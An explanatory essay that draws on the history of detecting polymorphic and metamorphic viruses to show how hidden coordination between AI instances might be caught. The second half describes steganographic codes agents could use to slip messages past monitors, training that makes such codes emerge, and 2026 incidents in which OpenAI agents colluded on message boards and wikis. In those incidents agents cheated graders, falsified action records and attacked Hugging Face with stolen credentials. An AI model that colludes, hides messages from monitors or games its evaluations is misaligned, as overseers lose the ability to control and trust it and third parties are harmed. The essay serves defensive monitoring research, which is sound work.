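# Lessons from polymorphic malware for detecting hidden coordination between AI instances

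## Malware that rewrites itself

Malware is software written to do something its victim has not agreed to, and a computer virus is malware that spreads by copying itself into other programs. Fred Cohen, who gave viruses their name and first theory in 1984, already allowed for copies that had "possibly evolved", as Beaucamps recounts in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (2007). Hardly any viruses did evolve until about 1990, when virus writers began to produce programs that changed their own code with each infection. Antivirus products mostly looked for fixed runs of bytes, so the companies that made them had to find other ways to detect these viruses. The contest ran for over a decade and left a good record of which defenses worked. That record is relevant to AI because AI agents can also put one message into many different forms.

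### What a scanner looks for

The first antivirus programs did little more than search for strings. A researcher took apart a captured virus and picked a sequence of bytes, called a signature, that occurred in every copy of the virus and (as far as anyone knew) in no other program. The researcher added the signature to a list, and the scanner reported any program on the disk that contained a signature from the list. Peter Tippett, who ran an antivirus firm, described the approach as "Look for the criminal and when you find him, get rid of him" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses*.

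A signature has to be long enough that it is unlikely to appear by chance. If the bytes on a disk were random, a given three-byte pattern would appear about once in every 16.8 million positions (256 × 256 × 256), or roughly once on a full 20-megabyte disk. A sixteen-byte pattern would almost never appear. Real code is far from random, so chance matches are more likely than these figures suggest, but *Metamorphic Virus* (Konstantinou, 2008) gives sixteen bytes as usually enough for 16-bit viruses, with longer strings sometimes necessary for the later 32-bit ones.

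The method was practical at the time. The specialist journal Virus Bulletin (1990) counted 14 known PC viruses in July 1989 and 46 in January 1990, still few enough to list in a table with a signature beside most names. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) reports that by November 1996 there were more than 10,000 for DOS, the PC operating system of the day. Scanners kept up by searching less of each program. Most viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the program they infected, so a scanner could skip the middle. Some scanners started at the first instruction a program would execute, followed any jumps, and searched only where the jumps led.

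All of this assumes that the next copy will contain the same bytes as the captured one. The 1990 table already needed six separate patterns for a single virus, Vienna, because it existed in several variants. A version of its source code had appeared in a book, and other people had built new viruses on it. But someone had to write each variant, and a researcher could add a line to the table for it.

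### The decryptor as a signature

Cascade, which appeared in 1988, was the first virus to encrypt its code. Nachenberg explains the idea with a letter shift. Shifting each letter of VIRUS forward by one gives WJSVT, and shifting each by two gives XKTWU. Likewise, a virus that picks a new key for every infection has a different encrypted body each time, so a signature taken from one will not match the next.

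But a processor cannot run encrypted instructions, so the virus must also carry a short unencrypted routine, the decryptor, that restores the body before it runs. Cascade's decryptor was the same in every copy, so scanners searched for that instead. Nachenberg reports that most such decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which was usually enough to detect the virus.

Signatures taken from the decryptor were worse than the older kind. They were shorter, so scanners reported more uninfected programs as infected. Unrelated viruses could also share a decryptor, so a match did not establish which virus was present. That mattered for repair because the virus usually stored the bytes needed to restore the host program in its encrypted part.

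Antivirus companies got around some of this by attacking the encryption, a technique they called x-raying. Suppose researchers know that a virus's body begins with the byte E8 (in base-16 notation) and a suspect file has 71 in that place. If the virus combined every byte with one fixed key by exclusive-or, an operation that undoes itself when repeated, the key must be 99. The scanner then decrypts the following bytes with 99 and checks whether they match the known body. X-raying works only on weak encryption, which most viruses used. Layered encryption, or three or more operations on each byte, defeats it, as Skulason points out in *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*, and the few products that used x-raying mostly gave it up.

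### More decryptors than anyone can list

Virus writers next began to vary the decryptor. Whale, in 1990, carried a few dozen decryptors and used one of them at random in each new copy. Researchers call such a virus oligomorphic, from the Greek for "few forms". Each of Whale's decryptors was constant, so a scanner could have a signature for each, and Skulason confirms that a fairly large set of simple strings caught the virus reliably. A later Windows virus, Memorial, could build 96 decryptors. Ször and Ferrie write in *Hunting for Metamorphic* that listing them all was possible but no longer practical, and that most products instead decrypted the virus's body and matched that. Some products they tested still missed some copies, because nobody had analyzed the virus closely enough to learn every decryptor it could generate.

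A list of variants stops working altogether once the choices multiply. Take a decryptor with eight places at which the virus can choose, independently, among ten equivalent ways of writing an instruction. The number of possible forms is

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10⁸ = 100,000,000.

A virus with eight places that can each be written in ten ways has 100 million possible forms. Storing a sixteen-byte signature for each form would take 1.6 gigabytes, far more than a PC's whole hard disk held at the time. A ninth place would make the list ten times longer. In principle, a scanner that could find each of the eight places and check it against its own ten options would need only eighty entries. But the places are hard to find because a virus can also move them around.

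The virus 1260, also known as Chameleon, appeared in early 1990. Mark Washburn had built it from the Vienna virus. It was polymorphic, meaning that it rewrote its decryptor in every copy, although the encrypted body was always the same once decrypted. Skulason analyzed it in the March 1990 issue of Virus Bulletin. The decryptor had eight working instructions. The virus scattered a random number of useless instructions between them and reordered the working ones wherever the order made no difference. The longest run of bytes common to all infected files was three. By the estimate above, a scanner that searched for those three bytes would raise a false alarm on almost any full disk.

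Skulason still found a way to detect the virus. Every infected file began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end, and the first 39 bytes from that point contained all eight working instructions in some order. To check this rule, a scanner has to run a small program instead of searching for a fixed string, and an analyst has to write that program for each new virus.

The Bulgarian virus writer Dark Avenger then packaged the technique for other virus writers as the Mutation Engine, or MtE, which came out in early 1992 by most accounts (Konstantinou gives 1991). They could attach it to an ordinary virus and get back an encrypted copy with a newly written decryptor. Dark Avenger posted it on electronic bulletin boards with instructions and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, a technical support phone number that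 nobody answered. MtE's decryptors had one byte in common, in a different position each time. According to Nachenberg, the more complex engines of this type can produce billions of billions of billions of different decryptors.

Scanners could still check code against the set of instructions that the engine was able to generate. Skulason describes a method developed for MtE that starts by assuming every file is infected. The scanner follows the supposed decryptor one instruction at a time and drops the assumption as soon as it meets an instruction that MtE never generates. If it reaches the end without meeting one, it reports the file. This worked because MtE used a limited set of instructions. The method could not have ruled out any files if the engine had used every instruction.

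The better antivirus companies quickly shipped detectors that found between 90 and 99% of MtE infections, then versions that found all of them, according to Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*. Ször and Ferrie cite tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Missing 10% is enough to make repeated cleaning fail. The user replaces every file the scanner reports with a backup, but the missed files remain and infect the clean replacements. The scanner misses some of these new infections too, and they accumulate with each round of cleaning until every file on the machine is infected and the scanner reports none. Virus Bulletin devoted an editorial in September 1992 to whether MtE detection had to be all or nothing.

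MtE was also flawed as a product, because a scanner that could detect one virus built with it could detect the others fairly easily. According to Computer Knowledge, only a dozen or two viruses ever used it. Polymorphic viruses in general had a bigger weakness, which was that the body under the encryption stayed the same. Antivirus companies began to run suspect programs inside a simulated computer until the body decrypted itself, and could then search it for an ordinary signature.

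### Viruses with no constant body

Metamorphic malware removes the constant body as well. The whole program changes from copy to copy, so decryption, where there is any, does not uncover a fixed text. Four kinds of rewriting do most of the work:

- **Renaming** exchanges the registers, the processor's small named storage slots, much as one might swap x and y throughout a proof.
- **Reordering** moves blocks of code around and joins them with jumps, so that they still run in the original sequence.
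- **Equivalent substitution** replaces an instruction with a different one that has the same effect. Subtracting a number from itself gives zero, and so does combining it with itself by exclusive-or, but the two instructions have different byte codes.
- **Junk insertion** adds instructions that change nothing that matters.

How hard self-rewriting malware is to detect depends on what it leaves unchanged. W95/Regswap, which its author released in December 1998, changed only the registers its code used. The order of the instructions, their types and the numbers in them stayed the same. On Intel processors, the first half of the byte for "put this number in a register" is the same for every register, so a search pattern with wildcards, some only half a byte wide, could still match every generation. Ször and Ferrie note that some scanners didn't support such wildcards, and that updating those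 products could take weeks or months.

Ghost, discovered in May 2000, reordered its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements. An older DOS virus, BadBoy, had eight subroutines and 40,320 arrangements. Search strings could easily detect both, because the code inside each subroutine didn't change. A virus can therefore have many variants and still be detectable by signature. Signatures fail when no stretch of code long enough to identify the virus appears in every variant.

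Other viruses of 2000 got much closer to that. Evol inserted junk between its instructions and also changed the characteristic numbers in its code, so a pattern based on those numbers was useless after the third generation. Zperm moved its instructions around, linked them with jumps and never assembled a constant body in the file or in memory. Ször and Ferrie write that a snapshot taken at the right moment during execution would show the complete decrypted body of a polymorphic virus, but that a complex metamorphic virus has no such moment.

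W95/Zmist, from the same year, broke the program it was infecting into its smallest elements, moved them to make room for its own code, and rebuilt the working program with that code mixed in. Ször and Ferrie considered it one of the most complex viruses ever written. It still left traces in the file's structure. In its encrypted form, it increased one data section's size in memory by at least 32 kilobytes without changing its size on disk. A scanner can check for that mismatch, but programs that unpack themselves have it too. Also checking for the virus's infection marker reduces the false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

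Simile, released in March 2002, had about 14,000 lines of assembly code, and roughly 90% of it was for rewriting itself. By then, scanners had little left to match except the program's behavior. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) ranks metamorphism as the hardest form of code disguise to handle and says search strings are useless against metamorphic viruses. Ször and Ferrie think perfect detection requires a routine that can recover the virus's essential instructions from any form the infection takes.

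Metamorphic viruses were also rare. Writing in 2008, Konstantinou knew of no real one in the wild since Simile, and blamed the difficulty of writing a decent engine. One virus writer whom Konstantinou quotes estimated that even the smallest engines were about 20 kilobytes, at least five times the length of a typical DOS virus. Antivirus companies therefore had far less practice against metamorphic code than against polymorphic code.

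### How to score a detector

A rule like the one for Zmist is sometimes wrong, and there are standard ways to measure its errors. Suppose a detector gives each file a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Four infected files score 95, 80, 60 and 30. Five clean files score 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5. The user flags every file that scores above 50.

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Here it flags three of the four infected files, so recall is 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here one clean file in five, or 20%. A recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate, because moving the threshold trades one against the other. A threshold of 75 eliminates the false alarms but cuts recall to 50%, while a threshold of 25 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%.

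AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The nine files make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one infected and one clean file. The infected files with scores of 95 and 80 score higher than all five clean ones, the one with 60 scores higher than four, and the one with 30 scores higher than three. The infected file's score is therefore higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

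A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be practical. On a machine with 10,000 clean programs and five infected ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 100 false alarms and at most five real detections. Signatures lasted as long as they did partly because, as Beaucamps notes, their false-alarm rate is tiny. Virus writers don't need to worry about false alarms in their own checks. Many viruses check whether they have already infected a file, and Skulason observes that a false positive only makes the virus skip one file out of thousands.

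Recall also depends on which cases the tester collected. Skulason describes an antivirus company that obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus that a magazine-style comparative review was going to use. The company could not detect the virus, so it seems to have added a few search strings that matched those samples. Its product scored 100% in the review, but later examination showed that it detected 5% of the virus's copies.

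## How AI instances can hide that they are coordinating

An AI instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task. A company may run thousands of instances of one model at once, often as agents, which act through software tools as well as answering questions. Instances collude when they coordinate without their operator's authorization and work against the operator or someone else. A monitor, which can be a person or another system, looks for collusion by examining the instances' messages, actions or internal states. Cryptographers were studying how to get a message past a monitor several years before the first polymorphic virus appeared.

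### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined two accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter, and would stop the correspondence on seeing either an escape plan or a cipher. Their letters therefore have to look ordinary and still tell the other prisoner what to do. In Simmons's version the warden may also forge letters, so each prisoner needs a way to tell whether a letter is genuine.

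Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking content so that its presence goes unnoticed. Encryption hides only the meaning. The body of an encrypted virus such as Cascade, for example, was unreadable but easy to see. Two parties who need to hide the message itself from a monitor depend on a shared secret, which can be a key, convention or instruction, that lets the recipient but not the monitor read it.

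The classical definition of successful steganography is statistical. It requires that, for every possible text,

P(text | hidden message) = P(text | no hidden message).

When this holds, the warden cannot learn from reading a letter whether it contains a message. Suppose the prisoners write "night" to mean yes and "evening" to mean no. Innocent letter writers choose "night" 30% of the time, but the prisoners say yes half the time. A warden who counts 1,000 such choices will find about 500 uses of "night" where 300 would be normal, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 30. But if the prisoners say yes 30% of the time, the count will look normal.

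The warden has to know the 30% figure to count at all. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows the equivalent figure for text written by AI. Normal writing differs between models and training methods. A monitor also can't collect innocent samples for comparison without already knowing which samples are innocent, which is what it is trying to find out. The paper therefore defines a message as steganographic if it helps an agent that can decode it more than it helps a comparable agent that cannot. By this definition, the same message can be hidden from a weak monitor and plain to a stronger one.

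Hidden coordination is collusion through messages that the monitor can see but cannot tell from innocent ones. The term excludes instances that communicate where the monitor never looks and instances that can collude without communicating.

### Two sellers and a price

Two shops sell the same printer on an online marketplace, and each has an AI agent set its prices. The agents are allowed to message each other about shared deliveries, and the marketplace's monitor reads the messages. Each printer costs the shop $60. Every day 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. With both prices at $90, each shop makes 50 × $30 = $1,500 a day. Competition should bring the price down, and customers pay more if it doesn't.

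The agents could make an open agreement to prevent that. One writes "Let's both stay at $90" and the other accepts. A monitor can catch this with an antivirus-style signature, such as the phrase "both stay at".

An agent can reword a price agreement by writing that neither shop gains anything by going below ninety, or that the present price seems to suit everyone. This avoids the phrase on the monitor's list, and there are far too many other wordings to list. But any reader who understands the sentence can still recognize the proposal, so the monitor needs better comprehension rather than knowledge of a secret.

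The agent can use a private code. It writes that Tuesday's delivery will be late, which the pair understand to mean "hold the price". That convention might come from an earlier conversation, their instructions or their training. A monitor that understands every word still learns only that a delivery will be late. This is the prisoners' problem, and it is the only one of the sellers' options that counts as steganography.

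The agents may also coordinate without any hidden messages. Suppose each has learned that the other matches a price cut the next day. An agent that drops to $80 gets all 100 customers for one day and makes 100 × $20 = $2,000, which is $500 more than it made at $90. From then on, both shops charge $80 and make 50 × $20 = $1,000 each, which is $500 less than at $90. The second day cancels the agent's gain, and every further day costs it another $500. Each agent can work this out alone and stay at $90, so their shared incentives align them even though their messages really are about deliveries.

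The price is $90 in all these cases. A monitor that checks only prices can't distinguish them from each other or from a market where the shops' own costs have risen. A monitor that checks only messages should catch the open agreement, can catch the reworded one if it interprets the wording well enough, and will have difficulty detecting the private code. It can't detect coordination between agents that never discuss the price.

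### Formatting, word choice and meaning

A text offers three kinds of place for a private code. Anwar and colleagues call them structural, syntactic and semantic.

A structural code uses formatting, such as extra spaces, invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look the same on the screen, and leaves the words unchanged. A syntactic code uses the choice between wordings that mean the same thing. For example, the choice between "big" and "large" can carry one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A semantic code uses the meaning of the text: which facts the writer includes, whom the text mentions, or how favorably it describes a situation. A late delivery in the sellers' messages is a semantic code.

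Four choices between two synonyms give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, so one seller could signal any of 16 prices to another in a couple of ordinary sentences. The number of possible polymorphic decryptors multiplies in the same way, but a virus varied its form only to avoid matching a list of known signatures, so it didn't matter which form a copy took. Two agents with a code can give each form a different meaning, so 100 million forms can distinguish 100 million messages.

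Anwar and colleagues tested six codes, two structural, two syntactic and two semantic, in a task about bank loans. One model summarized an application, and another run of the model used the summary to decide whether to accept it. The "correct" decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, though a model that didn't know this could get about 70% of the decisions right from the applicant's finances. The codes hid the applicant's nationality in the summary. One structural code put headings in capitals or lower case, and the other marked list items with numbers or dashes. One syntactic code used either "employment" or "job" throughout, and the other used either the active or the passive voice. One of the semantic codes presented the applicant's education and occupation as strengths for one nationality and as weaknesses for the other. Models trained to use any one of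 the six codes got every decision right.

Each of these codes carried a single bit, which was enough to settle every loan. The sellers would also need only one bit to choose between holding the price and cutting it. So a monitor can't assume that a channel is harmless just because it carries little information. Rewording the text is one possible defense, but even a perfect paraphrase keeps the meaning, so any code carried by the meaning would survive.

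### The message boards of 2026

The largest known cases of unauthorized coordination between AI instances came to light in the summer of 2026, and they involved almost no steganography.

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that were stuck on them looked for another way to pass. They found that they shared an internal store of software packages, where they could leave messages as folder names. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and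 files in about five days.

The agents mostly coordinated on cheating. They believed that a grading program would read the record of their actions and fail them for using the wrong flaw, so they divided up the work of studying the program and trying to trick it. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could use the results. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely hoping to learn how the grading program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not include the check they were trying to evade.

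The agents wrote to each other in a compressed but mostly readable shorthand. The first message on the main board was zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA, in which an agent gave its task and asked for ideas. Agents posted larger files in encoded pieces to fit them on the board, and METR decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified. One agent that came across the board called it a "covert mailbox" in its reasoning, but METR found only rare and weak signs of agents thinking about how to avoid detection by people. The clearest signs were the harmless-sounding labels that agents gave to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face.

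The agents thought much more about automated checks. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications the agents had made as tests. METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and instances of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. METR could not rule out that these readers had misled it. Its finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is therefore weaker than its finding that the messages were readable, which anyone can confirm by looking at them.

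OpenAI had several chances to notice. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first such message on May 12, during training, and an internal team saw message-board activity in late May. On July 4 the agents overloaded the package store, and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but the people in charge of the response didn't know what the board meant, and agents set up a new one within days. OpenAI made the discovery after July 19, when a security alert about unusual credential use led to an investigation. It was already using monitors that read models' reasoning, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

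Once investigators knew where to look, signature scanning, an old method, worked very well. The agents had begun their messages with "zz" so that they would come first in reverse alphabetical order. Those two letters picked out about 1.2 million relevant entries from some 20 million in that part of the store. OpenAI found 1,196 agents' transcripts by searching for the name of the board followed by "zz". Agents that have arranged nothing in advance have to make their messages easy for one another to find, which also makes them easy for a monitor to find.

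The agents also had a problem with forged letters, because anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and used them to prove who had written a letter, while leaving the text readable to anyone.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (von Arx and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by a separate group of agents on the public internet, mostly on a German-language wiki that people had almost stopped editing. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, were doing timed research tasks and were supposed to read the web without writing to it. They posted answers for one another, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. The paper calls this collusion, meaning cooperation to gain an advantage on the task in a way the developers did not intend.

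These posts were in plain view as well. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator of the wiki deleted them as spam on June 2, two weeks before the activity surged. When agents later saw that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, one posted a warning in ordinary English with the name of a backup page. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, and the posting stopped almost completely the next day. The public heard about the posts only in September. After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and colleagues had looked for other agents on the internet and asked a language model what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to, and its list included old wikis.

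A German researcher then used the posts to look for more, having an AI agent search the web for the odd names those agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Within days, a volunteer group had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds were a handful of posts, and many remained unconfirmed. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

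In the example of the two sellers, all of this corresponds to agreeing openly in places that no monitor was reading. The most direct remedy is to monitor those places. The incidents are much weaker evidence of how common private codes are, because a search for repeated names and phrases finds only agents that repeat them and would miss two agents with a good code.

### Codes that emerge from training

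Agents gain nothing from a secret code if nobody is watching them. Training can give a model a reason to use one if it rewards the model for completing a task and penalizes it whenever a monitor sees how it did so.

The simplest demonstration used a signature scanner as the monitor. As Anwar and colleagues recount, Skaf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve reasoning problems while evading a program that searched its text for banned strings. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Without being taught to, the model learned to replace banned characters with near-identical ones and banned words with equivalents, much as metamorphic viruses swapped in equivalent instructions. A reader who paid attention to meaning could still follow the text.

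Training can also go further and produce a code that outsiders can't read. The loan test described above comes from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in which a model wrote a summary and then made the decision from it. Anwar and colleagues repeated a version of this experiment. They rewarded the model for summaries with a negative tone about applicants of one nationality and a positive tone about the other, and penalized it for naming the nationality. The trained model reached about 90% accuracy, well above the 70% available from honest use of the finances. But when the trained model and the model from before this training were both tested on the summaries, each got about 88% right, so the tone was a signal that any competent reader could pick up. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same kind of public signal early in training. After many more rounds, their model moved to a private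 signal that helped it more than it helped an untrained copy.

In those experiments, one model communicates with itself from one step to the next. Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, studied hidden communication between models. They trained the models against an overseer, with rewards that unintentionally favored passing on information the overseer was meant to block. One method changed the model's weights, and the other only fed the results of earlier attempts back into its prompt. Steganographic collusion emerged from the rewards, without the researchers giving the models a code to use. A marketplace that penalized every visible mention of price but still rewarded profit would put similar pressure on the sellers.

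The evidence on how well models can do this without special training is older. In 2024 Motwani and colleagues were among the first to study secret collusion between language models, and they and others showed that prompting or further training could get models to use an explicit code. In April 2026 Anwar and colleagues wrote that models still had only a rudimentary ability. Models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the required text became more complex. They based this on 2025 tests by Zolkowski and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 2025 results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

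Instances of the same model may also need less of a shared secret than two prisoners would. METR noticed that agents often understood a message at once even though it seemed to contain too little context to make sense on its own. METR suggests that the agents already had most of the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. Anwar and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. Ordinary copies of GPT-4.1 got more out of the coded text than the newer GPT-5 did. A monitor from the same model family may therefore have an advantage over a stronger model from outside it.

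Strange-looking text is a poor sign of hidden coordination. OpenAI's o3 model used odd words in its reasoning, and nobody has established whether they were a code or a harmless by-product of training. A monitor that flags odd text would raise false alarms on harmless by-products and miss many real codes, because a code can look like normal text.

### What the comparison with malware assumes

Three parts of a polymorphic virus have rough counterparts among colluding agents. The body corresponds to the content the agents need to share, such as the instruction to stay at $90. The decryptor corresponds to the shared secret and the agent that applies it. The mutation engine corresponds to the language model, which can express the same content in any number of ways.

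The sellers' options also correspond fairly well to the types of virus. An open agreement is like an unencrypted virus, which a string search can find. A reworded agreement is like a metamorphic virus, since all the wording changes but the function stays the same. A private code is like an encrypted virus body. Coordination without a message has no good counterpart, because a virus can't act without code.

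Agents have two advantages over viruses in avoiding detection. A researcher who captures a copy of a virus also has its decryptor, but an agent's message doesn't have to include the secret needed to decode it, which can stay with the recipient. Rewriting is also much easier for agents, because every language model can paraphrase, while few virus writers could produce a decent metamorphic engine. A model can also draw on the whole language, whereas MtE had a limited set of instructions to choose from.

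The case for borrowing antivirus methods anyway rests on four premises:

1. Something that matters stays constant under rewriting.
2. The recipient must decode hidden content before it can have an effect.
3. The defender can obtain the decoder and run it safely.
4. The defender can recognize the harm once the content is in the open.

All four premises are open to doubt for AI agents. They were reasonable for polymorphic viruses because running a captured copy in a simulated computer exposed a constant body that an ordinary signature could identify.

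If two AI sellers coordinate through messages, they can vary the wording or the code, but every version probably has to have the same effect, which is to get the other agent to hold its price at $90. If they settle on $90 without communicating, a message monitor has nothing to examine.

A recipient can't act on a hidden message it can't interpret, just as a virus's encrypted body can't run until it is decrypted. But the processor decrypts the virus in memory, where an emulator can look for the restored body. A model may take in a hidden instruction without ever writing it out, and the effect may come much later. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a recipient that acts on the hidden information only after the test is over.

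The third depends on who the defender is. A company can run more copies of its own model, but a marketplace has no such access to the agents its sellers use. The method can fail even inside a company. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had driven most of the attack. METR could read that model's transcripts but could not question it.

The fourth is easy to take for granted with viruses because a signature either matches or doesn't, but intentions are harder to judge. One agent in the July incident used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a label that made it sound like routine diagnostics. The AI that METR used to read the transcripts reported the episode without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewed the report and judged that it might have overstated the episode's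 seriousness, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

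## Running suspect code in an emulator

An emulator is a program that imitates a computer. It reads another program's instructions one at a time and works out what each would do, but applies the results to imitation registers and memory, so the program doesn't harm the real machine. Veldman, who wrote the ThunderBYTE scanner, recalls in *EMULATORS for Generic Decryptors* that around 1993 several antivirus companies were separately building emulators into their scanners to deal with polymorphic viruses, and that they kept this secret for a long time. Virus writers couldn't see how scanners were detecting new polymorphic viruses on the day they came out, and kept making their decryptors more varied, which didn't prevent detection.

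Running suspect code in an emulator to expose a virus is called generic decryption. Every working copy of a polymorphic virus must carry a working decryptor, so the defender doesn't need to recognize the decryptor or know the key. When the file runs, the virus decrypts its own body, which is the same in every copy.

### From loading the file to matching the body

Nachenberg divides a generic decryption scanner into three parts. The emulator runs the suspect program. The signature scanner searches the emulator's memory for known virus bodies. The emulation control module decides when to search and when to give up. They work together as follows:

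1. The scanner loads the suspect file into the emulator's memory, along with an imitation of the operating system.
2. The emulator starts at the instruction that would run first on a real machine. In an infected file this is usually part of the decryptor or a jump to it.
3. As the program runs, the scanner records which areas of memory it has executed and which it has changed. A decryptor has to write the restored body somewhere, so the body will be in a changed area.
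4. The control module pauses the run from time to time, and the signature scanner searches the recorded areas.
5. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. Otherwise the control module either continues the run or ends it and reports the file as clean.

In Nachenberg's letter-shift example, one copy has encrypted the body VIRUS as XKTWU. Each pass of the decryptor's loop shifts one letter back by two, so the memory changes from XKTWU to VKTWU, then to VITWU. After five passes it contains VIRUS, and the signature matches. Another copy might start from WJSVT and use a different loop, but it would end with the same five letters.

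*Polymorphic virus detection module*, a patent filed in 1995, describes shortcuts for the scanner. The scanner marks which pages of memory the program changes. If the program has changed fewer than 32 bytes in total by the end of a run, the scanner ignores those pages, because all polymorphic viruses known at the time changed far more than that when they decrypted themselves.

Matching the body also reduced the false alarms and mistaken identifications that came with decryptor signatures, and it was much less work for researchers. Nachenberg reports that adding a new polymorphic virus to a scanner took minutes or hours, compared with days or months for a hand-written detection program. Veldman could make a signature in a minute for a virus that had taken its author weeks to write.

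### How long to run each file

Emulation ends when a virus signature matches, but most files are clean and never produce a match, so the control module needs a limit on how long to run each file. Nachenberg writes that emulating every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but would be too slow for users. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss viruses whose decryptors begin with junk instructions.

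The 1995 patent sets the limit at 1.5 million instructions per file. *Improving proactive detection of packed malware* (Stepan, 2006) gives an emulator's speed as about 10 million instructions a second on an average PC. At that speed, emulation would take at most 0.15 seconds per file, or 25 minutes for a disk with 10,000 programs. A 1995 PC would have been much slower.

What the budget buys depends on the virus's decryption loop. Veldman gives the example of SMEG, whose decryptor can be up to 2,000 instructions long and restores only one byte on each pass. Its body is about 2,000 bytes long, so decrypting all of it takes

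2,000 instructions × 2,000 bytes = 4,000,000 instructions.

The table shows how different budgets would perform against a loop of this length and one ten times longer, assuming the emulator runs 10 million instructions a second.

| Budget per file | Longest time per file | Longest time for 10,000 files | Bytes restored, 2,000-instruction loop | Bytes restored, 20,000-instruction loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
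| 1.5 million | 0.15 seconds | 25 minutes | 750 | 75 |
| 4 million | 0.4 seconds | 67 minutes | all 2,000 | 200 |
| 40 million | 4 seconds | 11 hours | all 2,000 | all 2,000 |
| 3 billion | 5 minutes | 35 days | all 2,000 | all 2,000 |

In the worst case, an emulator limited to the patent's budget would decrypt only 750 bytes of SMEG, but that is plenty for a signature if the researcher takes it from the part that the virus restores first. With the longer loop, the researcher would have only 75 bytes to choose from.

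Virus writers have the advantage because emulation is slow. Stepan estimates that it is several hundred times slower than running a program directly. If the factor is 400, SMEG takes 0.4 seconds in an emulator but only a thousandth of a second on the real processor. A loop a hundred times longer would take a tenth of a second to run directly and 40 seconds to emulate.

Packers also made emulation take longer. A packer is a tool that compresses a program and adds a routine to unpack it when it runs. By 2006, more than half of the new malware samples that Stepan saw were old malware put through a packer. Decrypting an older virus had taken a couple of million instructions at most, but unpacking a large file could take hundreds of millions or even billions. Emulating a billion instructions takes 100 seconds at Stepan's speed.

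Stepan's answer was dynamic translation. An ordinary emulator decodes each instruction every time it comes up, even on the millionth pass through a loop. Dynamic translation converts a block of instructions once into safe code for the real processor, then reuses that code on every later pass. This helps most with loops, which make up most of unpacking. *Full potential of dynamic binary translation for AV emulation engine* (2006), a conference talk by Jim Wu, puts the gain at 5 to 15 times, which would reduce the 100 seconds to between 7 and 20, still tens of times slower than the real machine.

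### Stopping early on clean files

A scanner can have a larger emulation budget if it rarely uses all of it. Early control modules looked for signs that a program was or was not decrypting itself. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) illustrates this with rules that start every file at a 10% estimated probability of infection and continue the run as long as the estimate is above zero. Overwriting a register before using its contents, which is typical of junk code, adds 1.2 percentage points. Going 100 instructions without writing to memory subtracts 5 points, and a call to the operating system subtracts 15.

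Under these rules, a single early call to the operating system ends the emulation. Virus writers figured this out. Veldman describes a virus, FinishPoly, that made many such calls and ignored the results. Scanner makers could adjust the rules, but a change that caught a new virus might miss several old ones, so they had to test each change against their whole virus collection.

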